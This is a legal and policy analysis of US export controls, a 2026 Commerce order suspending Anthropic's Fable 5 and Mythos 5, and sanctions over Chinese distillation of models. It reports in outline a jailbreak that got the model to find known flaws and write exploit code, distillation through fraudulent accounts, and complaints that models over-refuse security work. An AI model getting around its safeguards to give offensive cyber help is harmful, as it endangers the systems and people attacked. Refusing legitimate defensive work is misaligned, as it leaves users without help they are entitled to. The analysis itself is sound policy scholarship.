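The comparison with object code works better for foreign users in the United States than for users abroad, because the object code exception covers only transfers inside the country. Sending a program abroad is an export whether it is source code or object code. For users abroad, the developer has to rely instead on the fact that the model never leaves its servers. BIS also wrote the object code exception into the regulation, but there is none for model outputs. Distillation may also be far more practical than reverse engineering,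 since better defences against distillation reportedly helped to delay Zhipu's next flagship model.

Even so, someone who distils a model gets only new weights that imitate its answers, and does not learn the original weights or how the developer produced them. Distillation also takes a great many prompts. The risk could justify action against a customer that a developer knows to be harvesting answers, much as BIS holds people responsible for handing over a password when they know it will lead to an unauthorised release of controlled technology. It is a poor reason to require a licence for ordinary use, such as a hospital in Toronto asking about drug interactions.

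### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein raises the possibility that the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. The EAR's definition of technology covers any information necessary for developing or using an item under export jurisdiction, and a model can produce such information. If a user in Minsk asks for help with a controlled missile component and receives working production instructions, the developer has sent technology abroad. If the user is a foreign student in Boston, the answer is a written exchange, which section 734.15 treats as a release. Harvard Law Review accepts that this theory avoids the dispute over whether anyone has released the model.

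The developer cannot rely on the exception for object code when a model gives a user instructions in plain English or writes a program for them. The instructions are technology in a form that people can read, and the program usually arrives as source code.

But the theory justifies much less than a ban on using a model. Information that anyone can find in a library is published, and so outside the EAR. Many entries on the control list also cover only "required" technology, which BIS defines as the technology peculiarly responsible for the features that make an item controlled. A lesson in basic metallurgy would not qualify, even if a missile engineer needed it. The government would have to connect particular answers to particular controlled items. Harvard Law Review points out that the June order did not do this, and that users have only potential access to answers a model has not yet given.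 Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign use would have to be justified as a precaution, on the grounds that the developer's filters cannot reliably stop dangerous answers.

The theory would be difficult to apply consistently. Just Security argues that Congress and the agencies designed export rules for single transfers of fixed information between known parties, while a model generates new answers for people the developer may not be able to identify. A developer would have to classify each answer and establish the user's nationality before sending it. The theory could also obstruct safety work. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to try to get that help from it. An article in Lawfare warns that such evaluations may break export law. If a tester is a foreign national, a test in California that elicits this help could be an unlicensed deemed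 export.

### What a statute would have to add

The pending Remote Access Security Act would remove the main uncertainty by letting BIS regulate remote use without showing that anyone had moved or revealed the item. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS needs more authority than it has. The bill is modest evidence of this, since legislators often pass bills to settle doubts about existing law, and one chamber's vote does not change the meaning of an earlier statute.

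Even if the bill became law, someone would still have to decide which models need a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical limits in 0Y521, a holding category of the control list, so that every developer knew what concerned the government. A limit on training computation, like the one in the 2025 rule, is fairly easy to check but could miss a smaller model that gained dangerous abilities through distillation. A limit based on tested abilities would track the danger more closely, but the government would have to choose the tests, decide who runs them and let testers see the dangerous answers.

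A statute would need to specify whether the user's location or nationality matters. A developer can often infer a customer's country from a network address or payment card, but has no quick way to learn that a subscriber in Chicago holds an Indian passport. Congress would also have to decide whether a licence to use a model covers the model's answers. Otherwise, a licensed customer could receive an answer that needs a separate licence.

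Open models would remain a gap because the bill covers only items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. A cloud company could run an open model for customers anywhere without a licence, even if an equally capable closed model needed one. Although nobody can withdraw an open model once its weights are published, the licence requirement would fall only on developers that can still refuse a customer or withdraw a model.

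## The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Two weeks later the department let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order. The government had previously used export controls mainly to keep American technology from foreign buyers, but this order also led to Americans losing access to an American product.

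### Ten days from voluntary review to a ban

President Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary review, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days to design this framework, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released its models a week after the signing.

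The executive order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This means only that the section itself creates no such power, and a later clause preserves whatever authority agencies hold under other laws. Commerce could therefore still use export law against a model without breaching the order.

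Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The day after the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*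 recounts.

That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors, were stress-testing Fable 5, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026). They found prompts that got round its safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised concerns with the White House. Officials contacted Anthropic on 12 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

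### Recklessness or a narrow flaw

*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior administration official said Anthropic's "recklessness" over the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust. David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised Trump on AI, wrote in a 13 June post that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" (reproduced in the blog adendum2, 2026). Sacks was relaying conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. Another argument for the order, also in adendum2, does not depend on his account. It is that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a dangerous cyber tool that needed regulation, and so had a duty to repair any hole in the safeguards, big or small.

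Anthropic responded that evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that unlocks a particular task rather than a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company said someone had asked the model to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also said officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over findings like this, no frontier developer could release anything.

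By 30 June Anthropic had examined Amazon's report in detail and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed, as its first statement had not, that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

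If that comparison is accurate, the reported bypass gave attackers very little. A Chinese intelligence officer gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into a task that Kimi K2.7 can do. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, with a lot of revenue at stake, and tested only the examples in Amazon's report. A skilled attacker might have used the same bypass to get more from Fable 5 than those examples show.

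Officials may also have had other evidence. Semafor reported that they suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Fortune (2026) notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The two accounts of the calls are easier to reconcile. Politico reported that Amodei argued to senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Someone who believed that would resist withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and an official who thought the flaw was serious would call that resistance reckless.

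### The letter's two legal bases

Lutnick sent the order as an is-informed letter, the instrument BIS had used against Nvidia's H20. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Mayer Brown identifies the two provisions the letter relied on.

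The first is section 744.22(b) of the EAR (15 CFR 744.22). It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if it finds too great a risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia, or support such a user's work. For example, BIS could use this rule to stop an American company from selling radio equipment to a distributor suspected of supplying Russian military intelligence. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the two models.

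The second is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA, which authorises interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

Commerce may have cited both the military-intelligence rule and the emerging-technology power because each has a gap. The rule allows a private letter with immediate effect, but it concerns particular countries and users. The emerging-technology power can cover a technology whoever the user is. However, in a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said section 4817 requires before it labels something an emerging technology. They also asked for the factual basis of the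 military-intelligence finding.

The ban covered not just foreign spies but also a bank in Tokyo, a graduate student in Boston and Anthropic's own Canadian engineers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce some basis for its fear, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce usually sends is-informed letters about dealings with specific counterparties.

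Identity checks and closer monitoring would have dealt with disguised users better than a ban on everyone without a US passport or green card. The best defence of the wider ban is that people can hide who they are online. An officer in Beijing could open an account through a front company in Singapore, so a ban limited to China and Russia would mainly stop honest users. But the same officer could use a stolen American account, which the order did nothing to prevent. The letter also assumed that remote use of a model counts as an export, which is doubtful for the reasons given in the previous section. One customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

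### Why Americans lost access too

Turning the models off for everyone was the only safe way for Anthropic to comply that evening. Blocking foreign network addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had given it no time to build one. If it had tried to block only foreigners, any mistake could have been a crime.

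Lutnick seems to have understood this. According to a Wall Street Journal reporter's post collected by Backlist, Amodei said the ban meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point". If the quotation is accurate, officials used a rule about foreigners to stop a US company from serving Americans, which export law does not directly let them do.

The method works only while developers cannot tell American users from foreign ones. A developer that checked passports at sign-up could keep serving its American customers under a similar order. But few people would want to show a passport to use a chatbot, and officials might issue such orders more freely if they no longer caused a nationwide shutdown.

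### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined a working meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the government to lift the order. They warned that it could help America's adversaries more than it protected the country, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

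On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 because he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. It did not cover Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because officials could check a short list of its users.

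Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic has publicly described one technical change it made beforehand. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content, to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests are sent to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

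Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
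- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Nobody outside the talks can say which of these changes led Commerce to release the company from the order. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government, but Commerce published no list of conditions. Anthropic described the four commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The classifier is the only change aimed at the reported flaw, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending networks.

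That harm extends to security. During a July test, OpenAI's models broke into a company's network. Five senators later wrote that the company had to investigate the breach with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests.

### Questions from Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler declined to confirm or deny Jassy's warning but insisted that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler said the job belonged to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government.

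That answer raises a difficulty because, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own papers may not praise them so highly. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the office that Kessler named as the source of technical judgement thought well of the safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate.

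Kessler also testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not have to consult them in the same way before it sends an is-informed letter. This general practice does not settle the House members' question about section 4817, which concerns how the government identifies an emerging technology.

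Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not mean more national security.

On 3 August, the five senators, all Democrats, wrote to the administration to ask how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and how a company could answer the evidence against it (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026). They also asked what legal authority lets the government request changes to a model while raising the possibility of an export control. The order had ended a month earlier, but its criteria were still secret.

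### GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. It had planned to open them to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording suggests OpenAI told officials who the partners were. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reported that OpenAI had also agreed to let the administration screen users.

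OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". The company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

There was reason to suspect that the government had singled Anthropic out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. But *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a sign of a policy for the whole industry. That is probably right, though the two companies were treated differently. OpenAI received a request before launch and delayed a release, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties three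 days after launch.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The executive order requires a classified benchmark but does not classify the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out, so officials chose to keep it secret. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details.

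The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November, the White House declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

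The review appears narrow from what is known. Its threshold depends on cyber abilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that a major developer could decline to take part, or that the review could be too short to find the danger.

The testers' independence is also in doubt. Officials at Commerce's testing centre, which by November was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

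### Is this licensing?

Commentators with very different politics have called the result a licensing system. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, argued this within days of the order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, saw events as confirming its prediction that the "voluntary" programme would turn into preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can now decide in secret which models reach the public, and could favour friends or demand changes to what models say.

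The claim was literally true for Anthropic for 18 days, since the letter required a licence. For other developers, it depends on what happens if they ignore a government request. Kessler, who runs export controls, gave the plainest answer in July by tying the voluntary review to a penalty. Kessler told the House committee that companies had learned BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer stayed outside the executive order's process. Lutnick also used the language of approval when announcing the end of the controls, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

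Still, the commentators mostly rely on the same two cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The executive order creates no duty to submit a model, no court has upheld the legal theory behind the letter, and no developer is publicly known to have been punished for refusing the review. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare in October, uses the term in its full title but lists basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one analyst's view.

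"Licensing in practice" fairly describes the position of the leading American developers after June. They have to expect that a powerful model released against the government's wishes could be pulled. But they are worse off than licence applicants in one respect, because they lack the published criteria, deadlines and appeal of a normal licensing system. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. Anthropic had itself asked for a statutory power to block unsafe releases, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

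### The order as denial and as leverage

The order cut off access faster than any other measure described so far. Two models became unavailable worldwide within hours because their weights had never left servers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners. BIS has no comparable way to withdraw an open-weight model such as Zhipu's. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that let anybody attack power grids, the ability to shut the models off within an evening would have been extremely valuable.

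On the public evidence, the order denied attackers little capability, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed available throughout and could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. The organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find security flaws in their own software lost access to it for two weeks.

The order was more effective as leverage. Anthropic gave the government a new safeguard and wider access within 18 days, while ZTE took 89 days to regain its supplies. OpenAI accepted a staged release without a formal order. Two of the three conditions that helped in ZTE's case were present again. Anthropic could not replace what it had lost, and the government granted relief soon after the company acted. The third condition, a clear demand, was missing from the letter, so the two sides had to work one out in private. Anthropic was also unusually willing to cooperate. It had worked with the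 government on testing for nearly two years and wanted regulation, so some of these concessions might have come without the order.

Using such orders repeatedly could weaken the government's leverage. After Amazon's researchers reported a flaw, Anthropic, in which Amazon is an investor, lost its main product for weeks, so other testers may be slower to report flaws. Customers may also look for models that Washington cannot cut off. The senators noted that the share price of a Chinese developer on the Entity List roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence of such a shift because, if they meant Zhipu, the rise could also reflect its GLM-5.2 model reaching the global top three on a major benchmark that month. But a company that has suddenly lost access to a model has good reason to keep a second supplier, and only an open-weight model on its own servers would be beyond the reach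 of an export order.

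## Blocking sanctions and what they could do to an AI developer

The June order stopped two of Anthropic's products but left the company free to use banks, hire people and sell its other products. Blocking sanctions target the whole company by barring Americans from nearly all dealings with it. OFAC has not yet blocked a frontier developer, but in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that copied American models. Days earlier, the Beijing developer Moonshot had released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones.

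### From an executive order to a frozen account

OFAC needs a legal basis before it can sanction anyone. Usually the president declares an emergency under IEEPA and signs an order describing the conduct it covers, such as hacking American companies. Congress can also pass a sanctions statute with its own criteria. OFAC's staff then compile a file on the target and consult other departments. They need only a reason to believe that the target meets the criteria, and they can rely on classified intelligence. They do not warn the target, because it could move its money before the sanctions took effect.

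The freeze starts when OFAC publishes the company's name on its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List. Banks check customers and payments against the list automatically. A US bank that holds the company's money must move it into a blocked account and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

The 50 percent ownership rule extends a freeze to firms that a blocked company owns at least half of, but not to the company's own shareholders. If OFAC blocks a developer that owns 60 percent of a data-labelling firm and 30 percent of a chip start-up, the freeze also covers the labelling firm but not the start-up. Control without ownership does not trigger the rule, so a firm that a blocked company runs only through its board stays unblocked unless OFAC names it too.

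OFAC often issues a general licence on the same day, giving Americans a few weeks or months to end their dealings. Anyone who carries on after that risks a civil fine of about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC can fine even someone who did not know the other party was on the list. Deliberate violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Blocking sanctions bind US persons and dealings that touch the United States. Secondary sanctions threaten to punish foreigners, usually banks, for business that has no American link. In December 2023 President Biden authorised the Treasury to cut off foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Such a bank could lose its correspondent accounts, the accounts at US banks that it uses to make dollar payments. Several Chinese banks began refusing Russian payments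 soon afterwards, because that business was worth far less to them than access to dollars.

No comparable rule for banks covers cyber attacks and stolen technology. But OFAC can block anyone who materially assists a company blocked under the cyber order, and that could include a bank in Shanghai. The threat is hard to carry out against a large Chinese bank because blocking one would disrupt trade and finance far beyond China.

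### The milder ban on trading shares

The Treasury also keeps a list of Chinese companies that work in the defence or surveillance technology sectors. Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of a company on this list, but they can still do other business with it. The ban covers a subsidiary only if the Treasury lists it too.

In December 2021, the Treasury added SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that develops facial recognition software, to this list during the week of the company's initial public offering in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the offering by a few weeks and excluded American buyers, but still raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

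| Action by an American | Securities ban | Entity List | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the company's traded shares | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
| Paying for its chatbot | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Selling it an ordinary server | Allowed | Usually needs a licence | Barred |
| Dealing with a subsidiary it wholly owns | Allowed unless listed | Allowed unless listed, while the affiliates rule is suspended | Barred |

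A securities ban has no immediate effect on a developer whose shares do not trade on an exchange, but it might still be useful as a warning. A Just Security article proposes that the government respond to Chinese distillation in phases, using the securities list, the Entity List and a new sanctions order under IEEPA to change the companies' behaviour.

### Two legal grounds that exist already

The first ground is Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in April 2015. It lets the Treasury block people behind serious cyber attacks from abroad. It also covers companies that knowingly use trade secrets stolen by cyber means, if the theft significantly threatens US national security or the economy. Steptoe notes that earlier administrations seldom used these powers against trade secret theft.

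The second is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which became law on 5 January 2023. It covers foreign persons who knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the act also covers anyone who gave the theft significant financial or technological support, as well as the chief executives and board members of the companies involved.

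Once the president identifies a company, the act requires the president to impose at least five of twelve sanctions. These include blocking, placement on the Entity List, bans on investment and banking, and exclusion of the company's officers from the United States. The president can therefore choose sanctions much less severe than blocking. For an individual, the act requires both blocking and a visa ban.

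The State Department first used PAIPA on 24 February 2026, against Operation Zero, a St Petersburg company that buys and resells exploits (code or techniques that take advantage of software flaws). According to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploits from the contractor between 2022 and 2025. He sold them for cryptocurrency to a Russian broker, which the Treasury identified as Operation Zero, and was sentenced to 87 months in prison.

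On the same day that the government used PAIPA, OFAC also put Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates and four others on the SDN List under the cyber order. Operation Zero had not stolen anything itself, so the case showed that the government would treat a company that knowingly buys stolen property the same way as the thief. Baker McKenzie expects broader use of PAIPA sanctions to follow.

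On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). One was Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan. The others were MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus.

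OFAC blocked the property of all five Chinese entities and prohibited all transactions with them except the importation of goods, according to its *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), although the list it put them on has a mild-sounding name that begins "Non-SDN". The exception would help an AI developer far less than a company that exports goods, because an AI developer sells access to software. Americans have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

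The designation of MiraclePlus should worry venture capital firms. Investors in a developer accused of theft would normally expect to lose at most their stake, but this incubator and its funds are now blocked themselves. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

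### The charge against Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. In blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model, including Fable 5, for building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

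Bessent made his threat five days later on Fox Business. He said the administration supported open models but would examine Chinese ones for stolen American technology. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) quotes him as saying that if the administration found theft, "we have the ability to sanction them". On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, named Moonshot in a post on X. He wrote that it had distilled Fable 5 to build K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand.

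Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable 5's answers, and AI researchers disagreed about whether the dates allowed it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Because of the June order, Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about 18 days before K3 appeared. That is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be long enough for the last stage of training, in which a developer uses good examples to teach a nearly finished model to reason and write code. It is therefore plausible that Fable 5 improved K3 late in training, but much less plausible that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5.

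An earlier accusation, made by Anthropic in February, is more specific. Anthropic said that Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Deutsche Welle reports that Anthropic linked more than 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot and said they had targeted skills such as reasoning, programming and tool use. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but it also has the records of who used its models. These older exchanges could have helped Moonshot build K3 even if Fable 5 came too late to help.

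ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, but the Chinese government did. Its commerce ministry said that the accusations had no factual basis, that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and that the United States should stop threatening sanctions.

The Treasury had announced no sanctions on Moonshot by early December. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation either. The main practical response had come from Anthropic, which changed its service to make the model's reasoning harder for customers to extract.

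Diplomacy is one likely reason for the delay. On 23 September Bessent, who had made the threat, announced that the United States and China had extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He was also discussing an AI dialogue with Chinese leaders. Blocking one of China's best-known AI companies would have put the truce and the dialogue at risk. The truce does not rule out every designation, since the United States imposed the October sanctions over Google's secrets while it was in force. But those targets were much smaller, and a jury had already convicted Ding.

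### Is distillation theft of a trade secret?

Both uses of PAIPA followed a criminal case against an insider who took files his employer had kept secret. Williams pleaded guilty, and Ding's trade secret convictions stood even though the judge later dismissed the economic espionage charges. By contrast, no one at Moonshot has been convicted of a crime, and a company that distils a model collects answers that the developer sells to the public.

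Moonshot's lawyers could therefore argue that there was no trade secret to steal. American trade secret law also allows reverse engineering, so a company may buy a competitor's product and work out how it was made. On this view, Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms of service, which would be a breach of contract but not grounds for freezing its assets.

The government would answer that reverse engineering is lawful only when the buyer obtains the product honestly. The same law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of fake accounts. The government could also argue that the secret was what millions of answers revealed together. Its best argument would concern the private reasoning a model produces before it answers. A developer that takes steps to hide this reasoning can more credibly call it secret than the answers it shows customers.

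Think tanks and legislators do not agree on whether existing powers are sufficient. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that the government assess whether to designate DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and their leaders under PAIPA. Just Security's call for a new executive order implies that the existing ones are an imperfect fit. In Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require an assessment of who is carrying out "model extraction attacks" and a published list of the attackers, and would authorise sanctions on them, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 in April, IAPS reports. Four senators from both parties introduced a similar bill in August, according to *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial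 Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office.

Under either bill, the government would not have to show that distillation counts as "theft". It would still have to prove who was behind the fake accounts, which probably matters more in practice. Accounts can belong to resellers, and one account may carry requests from both a Chinese laboratory and an ordinary programmer.

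### If the Treasury designated Moonshot

If OFAC put Moonshot on the SDN List, with full blocking and a 90-day wind-down licence, the effects would differ for Moonshot's service, its investors, the American companies that run K3 and the people who have already downloaded it.

Moonshot charges app users and programmers for access to its models. Under blocking sanctions, American customers would have to stop paying, and US app stores and card networks would drop the company. Customers in Europe could continue under their own countries' laws, but many would struggle to pay, because a dollar transfer between two foreign banks usually passes through a bank in New York, which would have to freeze it. Chinese customers paying in yuan would notice little change.

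The same difficulty would affect Moonshot's spending. A data centre in Malaysia that rents it Nvidia chips probably has American lenders, suppliers or customers, and wants payment in dollars. The data centre would have reason to end the contract even if BIS had licensed the chips. A designation could therefore cause the long delays that Moonshot expects if it loses its overseas computing power.

If Moonshot were blocked, an American fund that owned its shares could not sell them, vote them or put in more money. US banks could not underwrite a sale of new Moonshot shares. Alibaba, one of Moonshot's investors, would not be blocked merely for holding its stake, and Americans could keep trading Alibaba shares. But Alibaba would have to consider whether further funding might count as support for a blocked company, especially after what happened to MiraclePlus. Chinese state funds with no business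 in America could replace investors who left.

**American companies that run K3.** At four bits per parameter, K3's weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, roughly the combined memory of ten H200 chips. Few people can run that themselves, so most American users get K3 from a company that hosts it. A host that pays Moonshot a fee or a share of revenue would have to stop. The position of a host that downloaded the weights and pays nothing is much less clear. It has no dealings with Moonshot, but OFAC could say it is using Moonshot's property. Cautious hosts would probably remove the model without waiting for a court to decide, because a mistake could be expensive and they could easily offer another open model instead. Hugging Face, where many developers publish open weights, would probably close Moonshot's account.

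**Copies already downloaded.** A freeze works only when a bank or company holds the property and can refuse to release it. No one has that control over copies already downloaded, so a freeze would affect them no more than Zhipu's listing affected its models. It would affect only Moonshot's ability to pay for its next model.

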